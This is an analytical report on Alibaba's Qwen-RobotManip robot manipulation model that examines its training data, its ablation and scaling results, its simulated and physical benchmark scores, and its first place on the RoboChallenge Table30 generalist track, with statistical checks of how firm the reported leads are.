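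These samples protect the backbone's general abilities during robot training. They cover image descriptions, spatial questions, text in images, charts and instructions in several languages. Some concern robots directly. For example, the model is given pictures of a half-cleared table and has to describe the scene, judge whether the task is complete and name the next movement. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus wrote the answers for these robot samples using later frames from the recording, which Qwen-RobotManip doesn't receive.

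The team mixed robot and vision-language data at a ratio of 9:1 and added up two errors:

L = L<sub>movement</sub> + 0.1 × L<sub>language</sub>

The first measures how well the model predicts movements, and the second measures how well it predicts the next word of an answer. The second has a small weight so that language doesn't dominate the training.

The vision-language samples were a small part of the mix but made a large difference. When the team pretrained a version without them, the success rate fell from 62.6% to 54.4% in the hard setting of RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, where the scenes differ from those used in fine-tuning. It also fell from 73.2% to 66.5% in the easy setting, and from 71.6% to 64.6% on a test of unfamiliar instructions. Some of the samples are proprietary, so other laboratories can't download all of the training data. The team didn't test a version with only the public samples,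 so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the proprietary ones.

"Open-source" data can also carry restrictions on its use. The data vendor Claru lists a seven-hour subset of EgoDex under a Creative Commons licence that bars commercial use and the sharing of altered versions. That listing doesn't establish the licence for the full collection, but a company would have to check each source's terms before using the same data.

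### Does human video help a robot?

To measure the value of human video, the team pretrained three versions of the model on a smaller scale. One used only robot data. In the other two, 30% of the training mix was human video, raw in one and converted in the other. All three trained for the same number of steps. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Pretraining data | RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, easy | RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, hard | LIBERO-Plus |
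|---|---|---|---|
| Robot data only | 72.9 | 54.7 | 87.1 |
| Robot data and raw human video | 73.4 | 55.0 | 88.4 |
| Robot data and converted human video | 74.2 | 58.7 | 89.0 |

The human video replaced robot data in the mix, so these gains can't come from longer training. More varied scenes and viewpoints are a likelier reason. On LIBERO-Plus, the largest improvement came in trials with a changed camera angle, where the score rose from 72.8% with only robot data to 80.0% with converted video.

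Converting the video mattered most in the hard RoboTwin setting, where raw video added 0.3 points and converted video added 4.0. On LIBERO-Plus, raw video alone accounted for 1.3 points of the 1.9-point gain. Raw video might be enough for a developer whose robot mainly has to cope with new camera positions.

Wang and colleagues tested other proportions. On their hard RoboTwin test, a model trained only on robot data scored 50.9%. The score was 53.5% with equal parts robot data and converted video, and 49.2% with three parts converted video to one part robot data. Each score comes from 2,500 attempts and has a standard error of about one point. The 2.6-point gain is modest evidence that converted video helps, and the 1.7-point drop from the robot-only score could be noise. On EBench's tabletop tasks, equal parts raised the score much more, from 39.6% to 49.8%. EBench's camera sits higher than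 RoboTwin's, closer to the view in egocentric video.

They also pretrained models with no robot data at all:

| Pretraining data | Hours | Hard RoboTwin test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw human video | about 1,940 | 28.1 |
| Video converted for one type of robot | about 1,237 | 31.7 |
| Video converted for 15 types of robot | about 18,561 | 33.5 |
| Video converted for 15 types, plus raw video | about 20,501 | 37.3 |

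Drawing 14 more robots into the same footage multiplied the hours by 15 but raised the score by only 1.8 points. This is a reason to give less weight to the 24,808 converted hours in Qwen-RobotManip's corpus, at least for tests on a familiar robot. The extra robot types may help more on a new robot, but this experiment didn't test that.

All four scores are also far below the 50.9% from robot data alone. Other groups have had better results with human video. *Developing Vision-Language-Action Model from Egocentric Videos* (2025) found that pretraining on movements extracted from such video was competitive with pretraining on real-robot datasets, and that combining the two worked better still. According to an abstract on OpenTrain, the HumanScale study found that human video worked better than the same amount of robot data, with success rates on physical robots 52.5% higher in familiar conditions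 and 90% higher in unfamiliar ones.

The choice of test may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues ran their tests on a simulated ALOHA robot, and their robot data included simulated ALOHA recordings, which gave that data an advantage over video of human hands.

They also tried the method on a physical two-armed ARX robot. They filmed people handling objects for about seven minutes in each of five scenes, converted the footage and added it to 20 teleoperated demonstrations per task. Together with pretraining on the equal mix, this raised the score for putting blocks in a drawer by 14 points and for inserting screws by 13, compared with using only robot data throughout. The scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks and come from only 20 trials each. Still, half an hour of filming takes little effort compared with more teleoperation.

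### What happened as the corpus grew

The Qwen team also pretrained models on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of its data mixture, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones. It then measured how well each model predicted movements in 154 tasks absent from all the training sets, covering 15 types of robot.

It did this for three ways of representing actions. The first listed each robot's numbers in order and filled the rest with zeros. The second used the 80-slot template, and the third, the full version, added the camera's point of view.

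With the template, the prediction error fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from 1% to 10% of the data therefore helped about as much as going from 10% to 100%. If that trend continued, another gain of the same size would require ten times as much data as the full current dataset. Without the template, the error for gripper movements was much higher and changed erratically as the data grew.

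Alibaba Cloud summarises this as "Alignment Enables Scale" and attributes the clean trend to the template and the camera-based movements together. But in the prediction errors, the template alone was enough to produce the trend. Adding camera-based movements further lowered the error for gripper movements, and made a bigger difference when the robot had to complete tasks.

A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will finish a task, so the team fine-tuned the models on RoboTwin's plain scenes and tested them in easy and hard settings. In the hard setting, the full version improved steadily with more pretraining data and reached 56.6% under end-effector control. The version without camera-based movements improved less consistently and reached 33.0%. In the easy setting, none of the three versions showed a clear upward trend.

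The results without robot pretraining fit this pattern. A version that went straight to fine-tuning scored 71.6% in the easy setting, close to the fully pretrained model's 73.2%. In the hard setting, it scored 22.6%, compared with 62.6% for the pretrained model. Fine-tuning alone can teach a robot to repeat tasks in the scenes it trained on, so a developer who tested only in those scenes could conclude that the 38,100 hours hadn't helped.

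Extra data can also lower performance when the action formats clash. In another experiment, the team added vision-language samples and recordings from other robots and simulators to the fine-tuning data. This raised the full model's score on the test of unfamiliar instructions from 71.6% to 75.8%, but the score of the version without camera-based movements fell from 35.0% to 0%.

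## Does Qwen-RobotManip cope with unfamiliar tasks and robots?

Qwen-RobotManip copes well with changed scenes and new instructions. It does less well on long tasks, and poorly on robot arms that differ a lot from the one in its fine-tuning data. Most of the evidence comes from tests in simulation that the Qwen team ran itself.

### Why high scores on standard tests can mislead

An in-distribution test uses scenes and tasks that resemble those in the training data, while an out-of-distribution test uses ones that differ. The two standard tests for robot models, LIBERO and RoboTwin, are usually in-distribution because developers fine-tune a model on the benchmark's own demonstrations and then test it in similar scenes. LIBERO has four sets of ten simulated tasks, with 50 attempts at each task, according to *WAMotor* (2026). RoboTwin has 50 tasks.

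The Qwen team argues that robot pretraining barely improves scores on such tests. It cites, for example, StarVLA, an open-source model without large-scale robot pretraining, which scored higher than the pretrained π0.5 on both benchmarks. The table gives success rates in percent. For RoboTwin, the first number is for the easy setting (plain scenes) and the number after the slash is for the hard setting (randomised scenes).

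| Model | Robot pretraining | LIBERO | RoboTwin, fine-tuned on plain and randomised scenes | RoboTwin, fine-tuned on plain scenes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarVLA | No | 98.0 | 85.7 / 87.3 | 58.1 / 10.6 |
| π0.5 | Yes | 97.6 | 82.7 / 76.8 | 73.1 / 47.9 |
| Qwen-RobotManip without robot pretraining | No | 98.2 | 88.7 / 88.4 | 71.6 / 22.6 |
| Qwen-RobotManip | Yes | 99.1 | 93.4 / 92.5 | 73.2 / 62.6 |

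The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* highlights StarVLA's fall from 85.7% to 10.6%, but the two figures differ in fine-tuning data as well as test scenes. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CogACT2*, describe two RoboTwin settings, one with 50 plain demonstrations per task and one that adds 500 randomised ones. They list π0.5's higher scores under the second setting, and StarVLA's 85.7% almost certainly belongs there too. With only the plain demonstrations, StarVLA scored 58.1% in plain scenes. The unfamiliar scenes therefore account for the drop from 58.1% to 10.6%, which is still severe.

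The claim that standard tests can't detect pretraining is also a little too strong. StarVLA and π0.5 differ in more than their pretraining, so the two Qwen-RobotManip rows make a better comparison. With varied fine-tuning data, robot pretraining raised scores by 4.7 points in the easy setting and 4.1 in the hard one. With only plain data, it helped mainly in the hard setting, where it added 40 points.

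The team argues that real users have only a few demonstrations from their own workspace, so they need a model that generalises from little data. This argument fits a household robot, but a factory robot that repeats one task at one bench under constant lighting is closer to the in-distribution case. Its owner could reasonably care more about the standard scores.

### How far ahead of π0.5 is it?

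The Qwen team's evidence comes from six simulated out-of-distribution tests, including two it built itself, RoboTwin-IF and RoboTwin-XE. The table gives success rates in percent for π0.5, for the base version of Qwen-RobotManip, and for Qwen-RobotManip-Context, which also receives a record of the robot's recent behaviour.

| Test | Main challenge | π0.5 | Base | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | Altered camera, starting position, wording, lighting and so on | 84.4 | 89.0 | 91.4 |
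| RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, hard | New background, lighting, clutter and table height at once | 47.9 | 62.6 | 69.4 |
| RoboCasa365 | Short and long kitchen tasks, some of them new | 16.9 | 35.9 | 33.8 |
| EBench | New backgrounds, objects and wording | 27.1 | 45.6 | 43.6 |
| RoboTwin-IF | New instructions | 49.6 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| RoboTwin-XE | New robot arms | 7.5 | 23.9 | not reported |

The technical report's headline comparisons use the better version on each test, which is Context for the first two and the base model for the others. This choice increases the lead over π0.5 by as much as 6.8 points, but either version would have won every test for which both versions have scores.

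LIBERO-Plus alters the LIBERO tasks in seven ways to produce 10,030 variants. The scores for each type of change suggest which abilities come from robot data. Without robot pretraining, Qwen-RobotManip handled new lighting (95.8%) and new backgrounds (95.5%) nearly as well as the pretrained base model, presumably because its vision-language backbone had already learned to cope with them. It did much worse than the base model when the arm started in an unfamiliar position (44.9% against 75.5%) or the camera moved (70.4% against 87.2%). Distracting objects on the table also hurt it more in RoboTwin-Clean2Rand, where its score dropped from 71.6% to 24.6%, while the base model's dropped from 73.2% to 61.3%.

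Scores on RoboCasa365 are lower because many of its tasks are long. *Harness VLA* (2026) divides the 50 test tasks into three groups. The base model succeeded in 68.6% of attempts at the 18 short tasks, 20.1% at the 16 longer tasks that also occur in the benchmark's training set, and 14.9% at the 16 longer tasks that don't. It therefore failed about six in seven attempts at the last group, though its score there was far above π0.5's 1.2%, and Alibaba Cloud advertises it as three times the next-best score.

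The technical report describes those last 16 tasks as set in out-of-distribution scenes, but the kitchens may have appeared in the training data. π0.5's 16.9% matches its score on the official RoboCasa365 leaderboard, which uses kitchens from the benchmark's training set, according to the *Auriga Technical Report* (2026). If the Qwen team followed the same procedure, only the tasks were new.

*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) describes EBench as a set of 26 tasks in household, retail and industrial settings. A two-armed mobile robot does jobs such as preparing food and assembling components. The test changes the background, the objects, the wording of the instruction, or all three. π0.5 scored 34.6% with new backgrounds and 23.3% with all three changes. The base version of Qwen-RobotManip stayed between 44.5% and 46.8% throughout.

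That is good evidence of robustness, but the model still failed more than half the time, no matter what had changed. Most of its failures must therefore have another cause, and task length is a likely one. The model completed 56.5% of simple pick-and-place tasks but only 29.9% of long ones.

### How fine-tuning can make a model ignore instructions

In one exception to the general pattern, the base model scored 85.6% on LIBERO-Plus tasks with reworded instructions, slightly below the 88.1% of the version without robot pretraining. Robot pretraining can apparently weaken a model's understanding of language somewhat.

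The Qwen team describes a more serious form of this problem in fine-tuning. If every demonstration with a stapler on the table comes with the instruction "press the stapler", the model can predict the movement from the image alone. Training rewards accurate predictions, and the instruction doesn't improve them, so the model can learn to ignore it. It will still do well on a test that pairs the same scenes with the same instructions, but if asked to move the stapler, it will press it. The team calls this "VLA-to-VA degradation", because the vision-language-action (VLA) model no longer uses language.

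A test for this problem has to offer several possible actions in one scene and let only the instruction determine which is right. *RoboInF* (2026) adds two requirements. The scene should stay the same when the instruction changes, since otherwise the new scene might cause a failure. The scoring should also cover everything the instruction specifies, so if it says to use the left arm, success with the right arm shouldn't count. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) uses a simpler check on existing RoboTwin tasks. It changes a noun in the instruction or replaces the whole instruction with a random sentence. A robot that still completes the original task can't be relying on the words.

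RoboTwin-IF ("IF" stands for instruction following) has five groups of tasks. The Qwen team fine-tuned every model on RoboTwin's plain demonstrations, then tested it with sentence patterns held back from training. The scores are success rates in percent.

| What the instruction asks for | StarVLA | π0.5 | Qwen-RobotManip (base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift one of four objects, named by colour and type | 11 | 44 | 79 |
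| Put one named object beside or on top of another | 13 | 20 | 57 |
| Open a drawer with one arm and put a microphone in it with the other | 0 | 15 | 42 |
| Press a stapler, or move it onto a coloured pad | 49 | 92 | 90 |
| Ring a bell, press a stapler or pick up a named object | 74 | 66 | 93 |
| Reported average | 29.4 | 49.6 | 72.2 |

The five scores in the π0.5 column average 47.4, but the reported average is 49.6. The other averages are correct. If the individual scores are right, Qwen-RobotManip leads π0.5 by 24.8 points rather than the reported 22.6.

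The first row is the clearest evidence that Qwen-RobotManip uses the instruction. A robot that picked one of the four objects at random would choose correctly 25% of the time, and Qwen-RobotManip lifted the right one in 79% of attempts. If the stapler test used its two instructions equally often, a model that did the same thing every time would score about 50%, close to StarVLA's 49%.

The scores also depend on physical skill. In the drawer task, a robot can understand the instruction and still fail to grip the handle, so a 42% success rate doesn't mean the model misunderstood the instruction in the other 58% of attempts. RoboTwin-IF also doesn't fully meet the fixed-scene requirement, since the team describes its scenes as "the same or similar".

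Liang and colleagues built a stricter test, RoboTwin-Instr, partly inspired by the Qwen team's. The robot starts from an identical image and position for every instruction in a group. Liang's team tested nine models, but not Qwen-RobotManip. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) describes another benchmark, which is also called RoboTwin-IF but has six categories of instruction. Its scores aren't comparable with the Qwen team's.

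Longer fine-tuning can make the problem worse. When the Qwen team fine-tuned its model only on RoboTwin's plain demonstrations, the RoboTwin-IF score peaked and then declined as training continued. Making vision-language examples 10% of the training mix greatly reduced the decline. Also adding recordings from other simulators and similar robots stopped it.

Adding only vision-language examples also raised the score for reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus from 86.9% to 93.9%. The team left this remedy out of its main results to compare models fairly, so those results may understate what careful fine-tuning can achieve. If a company fine-tunes the model on demonstrations from a single workbench, the model could lose language understanding in the same way, and the company wouldn't notice if it tested only the usual instructions.

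### What happens when the arm changes

RoboTwin-XE ("XE" stands for cross-embodiment) tests whether a model can control an arm missing from its fine-tuning data. The Qwen team fine-tuned Qwen-RobotManip and π0.5 on plain RoboTwin demonstrations from the AgileX ALOHA robot. It then replaced the arms with one of three other types and tested the models in the hard setting. The table gives success rates in percent.

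| Model and type of control | ARX-X5 | UR5 | Franka Panda | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, joints | 24.6 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 9.2 |
| π0.5, end-effector | 11.5 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |
| Qwen-RobotManip, joints | 37.6 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-RobotManip, end-effector | 42.9 | 22.8 | 5.9 | 23.9 |

The technical report gives Qwen-RobotManip a 3.2-fold advantage over π0.5, based on scores of 23.9% and 7.5%. Both figures are for end-effector control. π0.5 did better with joint control, at 9.2%. Someone choosing between the models would use each in its better mode, which makes the advantage about 2.6-fold.

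Joint control transfers badly between robots because joint angles are specific to each arm. On the UR5, Qwen-RobotManip scored 4.1% with joint control and 22.8% with end-effector control, which supports the team's decision to express movements from the camera's point of view.

Even so, the results get worse as the arms become less similar to those of the original AgileX robot, a decline that the 23.9% average doesn't show. In the hard setting with end-effector control, the base model scored 60.8% on the AgileX. It scored 42.9% on the ARX, which has six joints and a similar reach, but only 5.9% on the Franka, which has seven joints and a longer reach.

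The robots the team calls "unseen" were absent from the fine-tuning data, but the pretraining data included recordings of Franka, UR5 and ARX arms. The test also kept the cameras in the same positions and started the grippers in matching poses, which a user with a new robot would have to arrange. A completely new arm in a new setup would probably be harder for the model to control.

### How it did on physical robots

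The Qwen team also ran four sets of trials on physical robots. The table counts only attempts in which the robot reached the final stage of the task. The team doesn't report margins of error, so the last column gives exact 95% confidence intervals calculated from its counts. The intervals are based on the assumption that attempts within each set are independent and equally difficult, which is only roughly true.

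| Trial | π0.5 | Qwen-RobotManip | 95% interval for Qwen-RobotManip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trained tasks on the CobotMagic | 15 of 35 | 31 of 35 (88.6%) | 73% to 97% |
| Four altered tasks on the CobotMagic | 15 of 40 | 35 of 40 (87.5%) | 73% to 96% |
| Five tasks on the ARX after few demonstrations | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 (24%) | 13% to 38% |
| Four tasks on the ARX using skills from the CobotMagic | not tested | 22 of 40 (55%) | 38% to 71% |

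For the first two sets, the team fine-tuned Qwen-RobotManip on 22.9 hours of demonstrations from CobotMagic, a two-armed robot. The seven trained tasks included clearing a table, folding a towel and stacking three blocks. Qwen-RobotManip succeeded in all five attempts at five of the tasks, and folded the towel in four out of five. It did worst at passing a disc from one hand to the other and inserting it into a slot, which it managed in two out of five attempts.

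The four altered tasks added clutter, unfamiliar objects or changing light. Qwen-RobotManip succeeded in all ten attempts at stacking one bowl on another according to which was on the left or right, while π0.5 succeeded once. It put a banana on a towel under a flashing disco light nine times out of ten. It had more trouble with unfamiliar small tools such as a knife and a spoon, placing the correct one in six attempts.

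The two averages, 88.6% and 87.5%, don't show how much unfamiliar conditions affected the model, because they come from different tasks. The altered tasks only required it to pick things up and put them down, while the trained ones included folding, drawer-opening and precise insertion. The team would have had to run the same tasks with and without the changes to measure their effect.

The tests also used few attempts. A robot with a true success rate of p has a p<sup>5</sup> chance of succeeding five times in five attempts. A 95% exact interval leaves out the values of p for which a result at least that good has a chance below 2.5%, and p<sup>5</sup> = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.48. A perfect score in five attempts is therefore compatible with a robot that fails about half the time, and ten out of ten is compatible with a true success rate of 69%.

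In the drawer task, Qwen-RobotManip succeeded in all five trials and π0.5 in none. If the models were equally good, the chance of one model getting all five successes would be 2 in 252, or under 1%. The team's trials are good evidence that Qwen-RobotManip was better at some of these tasks, but they don't establish how reliable it is.

The third set of trials, which included the fruit task, most closely resembles the situation of a customer with a new robot and little data. In ten attempts at unscrewing a bottle cap, Qwen-RobotManip grasped the bottle nine times, unscrewed the cap four times and completed the final stage three times. It finished folding a towel in three of ten attempts. No model completed a screw insertion, although π0.5 and Qwen-RobotManip each passed the screw between hands twice.

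Across all five tasks, Qwen-RobotManip reached the final stage 12 times and π0.5 six times. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in five by chance, so this trial is only weak evidence that Qwen-RobotManip learns better than π0.5 from a few demonstrations.

In the last set, skills had to transfer from the CobotMagic to the ARX. The CobotMagic demonstrations covered skills related to the four test tasks, such as stacking. In ten attempts at each task on the ARX, the model succeeded three times at stacking two plates, five times at stacking blocks, and seven times each at putting fruit on the correct plate and putting paper balls in a bucket.

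The model did worse without parts of its shared action format. A version without camera-based movements scored 12.5%, and one without the 80-slot template scored 7.5%. Neither version stacked anything or put the paper in the bucket. The 95% interval for the better version runs from 4% to 27%, entirely below the full model's interval, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The trial supports the action format but doesn't show an advantage over competitors, since the team didn't test π0.5 here.

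### Have other groups confirmed or beaten the scores?

Outside groups don't appear to have replicated the simulated results. To rerun the tests, they would need the model's weights, which the Qwen team has said it has no plan to release. Liang and colleagues include Qwen-RobotManip in their comparisons, but they use the Qwen team's own figures. *Body and Soul* (2026) did check a rival model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, by rerunning it in 200 RoboCasa365 scenes. It measured 57.5%, almost exactly the 57.4% on the leaderboard. For Qwen-RobotManip, the main outside evidence is the RoboChallenge test on physical robots.

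Newer models have overtaken Qwen-RobotManip on at least three of the simulated tests. Liang and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia and several universities published one of them, CogACT2, in November 2026. It scored 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 91.4% for the better version of Qwen-RobotManip. In the hard setting of RoboTwin, after fine-tuning on plain scenes only, CogACT2 scored 74.0% against Qwen-RobotManip's 69.4%. CogACT2 has 2.4 billion parameters, about half as many as Qwen-RobotManip.

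The gap is much wider on RoboCasa365. *Axiom-0* (2026) lists ten leaderboard entries from 3 October 2026, led by Paimon-0 with 58.1%, and reports 62.3% for its own model. Qwen-RobotManip isn't listed, but its 35.9% would have put it just above the lowest entry. Paimon-0 also completed 36.7% of the long tasks absent from the benchmark's training set, more than twice Qwen-RobotManip's 14.9%.

RoboCasa365 scores are comparable only when the training and test procedures match. *Riemann-1.0* (2026) trains on 300 of the benchmark's tasks, then fine-tunes on the 50 target tasks. GR00T-N1.5, an older Nvidia model, scores 43.7% in that paper's comparison but 23.9% in the Qwen team's table.

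## How did Qwen-RobotManip do in the RoboChallenge test on real robots?

In June 2026, Qwen-RobotManip ranked first on the generalist track of RoboChallenge's Table30 v1, a set of 30 tabletop tasks on physical robots. It succeeded in 45% of its attempts, compared with 37% for DM0, the best model from another developer. The lead came entirely from one of the four types of robot. The test's organiser has ties to both DM0 and Alibaba.

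### Who runs RoboChallenge?

*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes the test and its first results. Two of its authors work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and the rest work at Dexmal, a Chinese robotics start-up. A RoboChallenge committee was founded on 20 November 2025, according to *RoboChallenge Annual Report* (Emily Chen, 2026). Chen, who presented the report for the committee, is Dexmal's general manager.

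Dexmal also competes in its own test with DM0, a VLA model it built with the Chinese AI company StepFun. DM0 had the best reported results on both Table30 tracks in early 2026.

Alibaba is an investor in Dexmal. It led a funding round of "hundreds of millions of RMB" in November 2025, according to Pandaily's *Dexmal Secures ~¥1B (~$140M) Across Two Rounds* (2025). Alibaba and StepFun both invested in a later round, according to Gasgoo's *Dexmal Merges with Atomix and Secures Strategic Financing*.

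Li calls RoboChallenge a third-party evaluation. Alibaba didn't run it, but the organisers had a model of their own in the test. The Qwen team entered anonymously as "Lira_generalist" and beat that model. Nothing suggests that the organisers favoured either model, and outsiders can check the scoring because RoboChallenge publishes its test recordings.

### How the remote test works

In RoboChallenge, each model runs on its developer's own computers and controls a robot over the internet. The model requests camera images and joint positions, then sends back movements, which the robot carries out in order. The developer can't cancel a movement after the model sends it.

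RoboChallenge started with ten robots of four types. The ARX-5, UR5 and Franka Panda each have one arm. The CobotMagic ALOHA has two, and the Qwen team used this kind of robot in some of its own trials. The tasks range from stacking bowls to making a vegetarian sandwich, and the organisers supply up to 1,000 demonstrations of each task for fine-tuning.

A person sets out the objects before every attempt, and small differences in their positions can change the result. When Yakefu and colleagues let developers set up the objects for their own models, the developers found positions where the robot was more likely to succeed and kept using them. RoboChallenge now shows the tester the first frame of a demonstration on top of the live camera image, and the tester moves the objects until the two match. The organisers keep these reference demonstrations out of the training data.

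This makes the scores easier to compare, but it also makes Table30 resemble an in-distribution test. Each task uses the same robot as its demonstrations, and the starting positions come from the same set of recordings. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* presents the result as evidence of "strong multi-task generalization ability". The result shows that the model can learn many tasks at once, but it gives little evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar objects, rooms or instructions.

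Yakefu and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't check what is running on a developer's computers. A developer could enter a set of single-task models as one general model, or even have a person steer the robot. The organisers rely on developers' honesty and encourage them to publish their models and code. There is no sign that the Qwen team broke the rules, but outsiders can't rerun its entry without the weights.

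### Two tracks and two scores

On the specialist track, developers can train a separate model for each of the 30 tasks. On the generalist track, one model has to handle all the tasks for a given type of robot. A generalist entry can consist of four fine-tuned models, one per robot type, so the track doesn't test whether a single model can control all four types.

The generalist track is much harder. π0.5 succeeded in about 43% of attempts as a set of specialists and 17.67% as a generalist. *DM0* (2026) reports 62.0% for its model as specialists and 37.3% as a generalist. Qwen-RobotManip's 45% was therefore the best generalist result, slightly better than π0.5's 30 specialist models but well below the best specialist result.

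RoboChallenge measures performance by success rate and process score. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes every essential stage of the task. The process score also gives credit for partial progress. Each attempt is worth up to 10 points, divided among the stages, and the robot loses half a point each time it retries a stage. The robot attempts each task ten times, so a task's process score is out of 100.

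Opening a drawer, for example, has four stages. The robot earns 2 points for reaching the drawer, 3 for turning its gripper towards the handle, 4 for pulling the drawer open and 1 for moving its arm back. The last stage isn't essential, so a robot that leaves its arm at the drawer still succeeds.

The two measures can differ widely. When Qwen-RobotManip had to wipe a stain off a table and throw away the tissue, it never completed the task but scored 72.5 for process. It got most of the way through but failed at some essential stage every time.

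### Where the lead came from

The table shows how many attempts succeeded on each type of robot, calculated from the success rates in the Qwen team's report. All three entries are generalists.

| Robot | Tasks | Qwen-RobotManip | DM0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-5 | 11 | 51 of 110 | 50 of 110 | 14 of 110 |
| ALOHA | 11 | 46 of 110 | 21 of 110 | 25 of 110 |
| UR5 | 6 | 31 of 60 | 35 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
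| Franka Panda | 2 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| All robots | 30 | 135 of 300 | 111 of 300 | 53 of 300 |
| Success rate | | 45% | 37% | 17.67% |
| Process score | | 59.83 | 48.43 | 31.27 |

On the two-armed ALOHA, Qwen-RobotManip had 25 more successes than DM0. On the three single-armed robots combined, it had 89 successes and DM0 had 90. DM0 did better on the UR5, with a success rate of 58.3% against Qwen-RobotManip's 51.7%.

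The Qwen team attributes its ALOHA results to the large amount of two-armed data in pretraining, including the converted human videos. This is plausible, since those videos all show a pair of robot arms, but the team didn't test it on RoboChallenge. DM0 was also unusually weak on ALOHA, doing slightly worse than π0.5 even though its developers had collected their own ALOHA recordings for training.

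The models differ in size too. DM0's language model has 1.7 billion parameters, while Qwen-RobotManip's backbone has 4 billion. (DM0's is itself a Qwen model, Qwen3-1.7B, so Alibaba supplied part of both competitors.)

The 27-point lead over π0.5 is harder to interpret. According to Yakefu and colleagues, college volunteers fine-tuned π0.5 for the test, using about 50 demonstrations per task. Physical Intelligence, which makes the model, didn't prepare the entry. A team with more resources might have got better results from the same model.

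Qwen had a second entry, "Atlas". 李 reports that Lira and Atlas were two versions of Qwen-RobotManip and took the top two places. Neither 李 nor the Qwen team's account of the challenge explains how the two versions differed or gives a score for Atlas. If the ranking used success rates, Atlas must have scored between 37% and 45%.

### How uneven was it?

Qwen-RobotManip succeeded in all ten attempts at four tasks and failed every attempt at eight others. The table shows some of the tasks where its results differed most from DM0's, with success rates in percent and process scores in brackets.

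| Task | Robot | Qwen-RobotManip | DM0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a faucet | ALOHA | 100 (100) | 70 (84.5) |
| Put a pen in a pencil case | ALOHA | 90 (95) | 20 (40) |
| Stack five paper cups and put them on a shelf | ARX-5 | 70 (83) | 10 (54) |
| Sort four electronic products into baskets | ARX-5 | 50 (60.4) | 0 (18.4) |
| Plug in a network cable | ALOHA | 30 (51) | 10 (26) |
| Stack one coloured block on another | UR5 | 70 (84.5) | 100 (100) |
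| Feed paper into a shredder | UR5 | 0 (15) | 30 (45) |
| Open a drawer | ARX-5 | 0 (47) | 90 (95) |

The drawer result is the most surprising. The process score of 47 would fit a robot that reached the drawer and turned its gripper towards the handle on nearly every attempt but never pulled the drawer open. Those two stages are together worth 5 points per attempt, or 50 over ten attempts, and a few retries would account for the 3-point shortfall.

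Qwen-RobotManip also failed all ten attempts to put a can opener in a drawer with the ALOHA, with a process score of 0. The same type of robot had succeeded every time in the Qwen team's own drawer task. The drawers and demonstrations were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but a customer couldn't have predicted the failure from the Qwen team's perfect score.

All the generalist models in the Qwen team's comparison failed to press three coloured buttons in order. Yakefu and colleagues found that models do badly when the camera image can look the same at different stages of a task. If a button looks the same before and after the robot presses it, a model that receives only the current image cannot determine which button comes next.

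The Qwen team highlights six difficult tasks on which its model averaged 36.7%, compared with 5% for earlier generalist models. They include the paper cups, the electronic products and the network cable. The model did better than its rivals on these tasks, so they show where it is strong but not how it compares overall. On the other 24 tasks, it had 113 successes and DM0 had 108.

### How firm is the 8-point lead?

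A simple calculation treats each model's 300 attempts as independent. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates is then:

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 300 + 0.37 × 0.63 / 300) ≈ 0.040

That is 4 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from just above 0 to about 16 points. On this calculation, the lead is barely distinguishable from chance.

Even that is optimistic as a guide to tabletop tasks in general, because attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike. If a model hasn't learned to pull a drawer handle, it will probably fail all ten times. Those ten failures reveal only one weakness, so they are much less informative than failures on ten different tasks.

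A more cautious method is to calculate the difference between the two models on each task and treat the 30 differences as the data. They range from 90 points in DM0's favour on the drawer task to 70 points in Qwen-RobotManip's on the pencil case, with a standard deviation of about 32. The standard error is 32/√30, or about 5.8 points, and the 95% interval for Qwen-RobotManip's average runs from 4 points behind DM0's to 20 points ahead. With another 30 tasks of the same kind, DM0 could plausibly have scored higher overall.

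The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that Qwen-RobotManip is better at these particular 30 tasks, because the choice of tasks no longer adds uncertainty. The standard error falls to about 2.7 points, assuming the attempts within each task are independent. Yakefu and colleagues warn that they aren't entirely independent, since attempts can share conditions such as the time of day. Before the organisers standardised the setup, they saw one model's success rate on one task swing between 0% and 100% between tests.

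The lead over π0.5 is much firmer, at 82 successes, whatever the reason for it.

### Does the model recover from its mistakes?

The Qwen team noticed that when a grasp slipped or an object fell, the robot often tried again instead of stalling or moving on to the next step. In one attempt at sorting electronic products, it dropped an object twice and placed it correctly on the third try. The team saw similar behaviour in pouring, folding, wiping and sweeping.

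These are observations, and the team doesn't report how often the robot retries or recovers. The team suggests that the model learned to retry from demonstrations in which the operator made a mistake and corrected it, but didn't test this. Retrying also isn't unique to Qwen-RobotManip. In the team's own example, DM0 tried three times to pick up an object in the same task but never got a secure grip.

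The process scores hint at how often recovery works. Qwen-RobotManip put three plates on a rack in all ten attempts, but its process score was 87.5. If retries account for all the lost points, the robot retried 25 times in total and still finished every attempt. It may have retried fewer times, since it also loses points for skipping a non-essential stage.

The published recordings would allow a proper count. PRM-as-a-Judge's *Leaderboard* already uses an AI model to re-score RoboChallenge videos for signs of progress, but its March 2026 edition came out before the Qwen team announced its result.

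### Does it still lead?

Qwen-RobotManip ranked first in the generalist track in June 2026, and that result applies only to Table30 v1. It is unclear whether the model still leads the track in late 2026.

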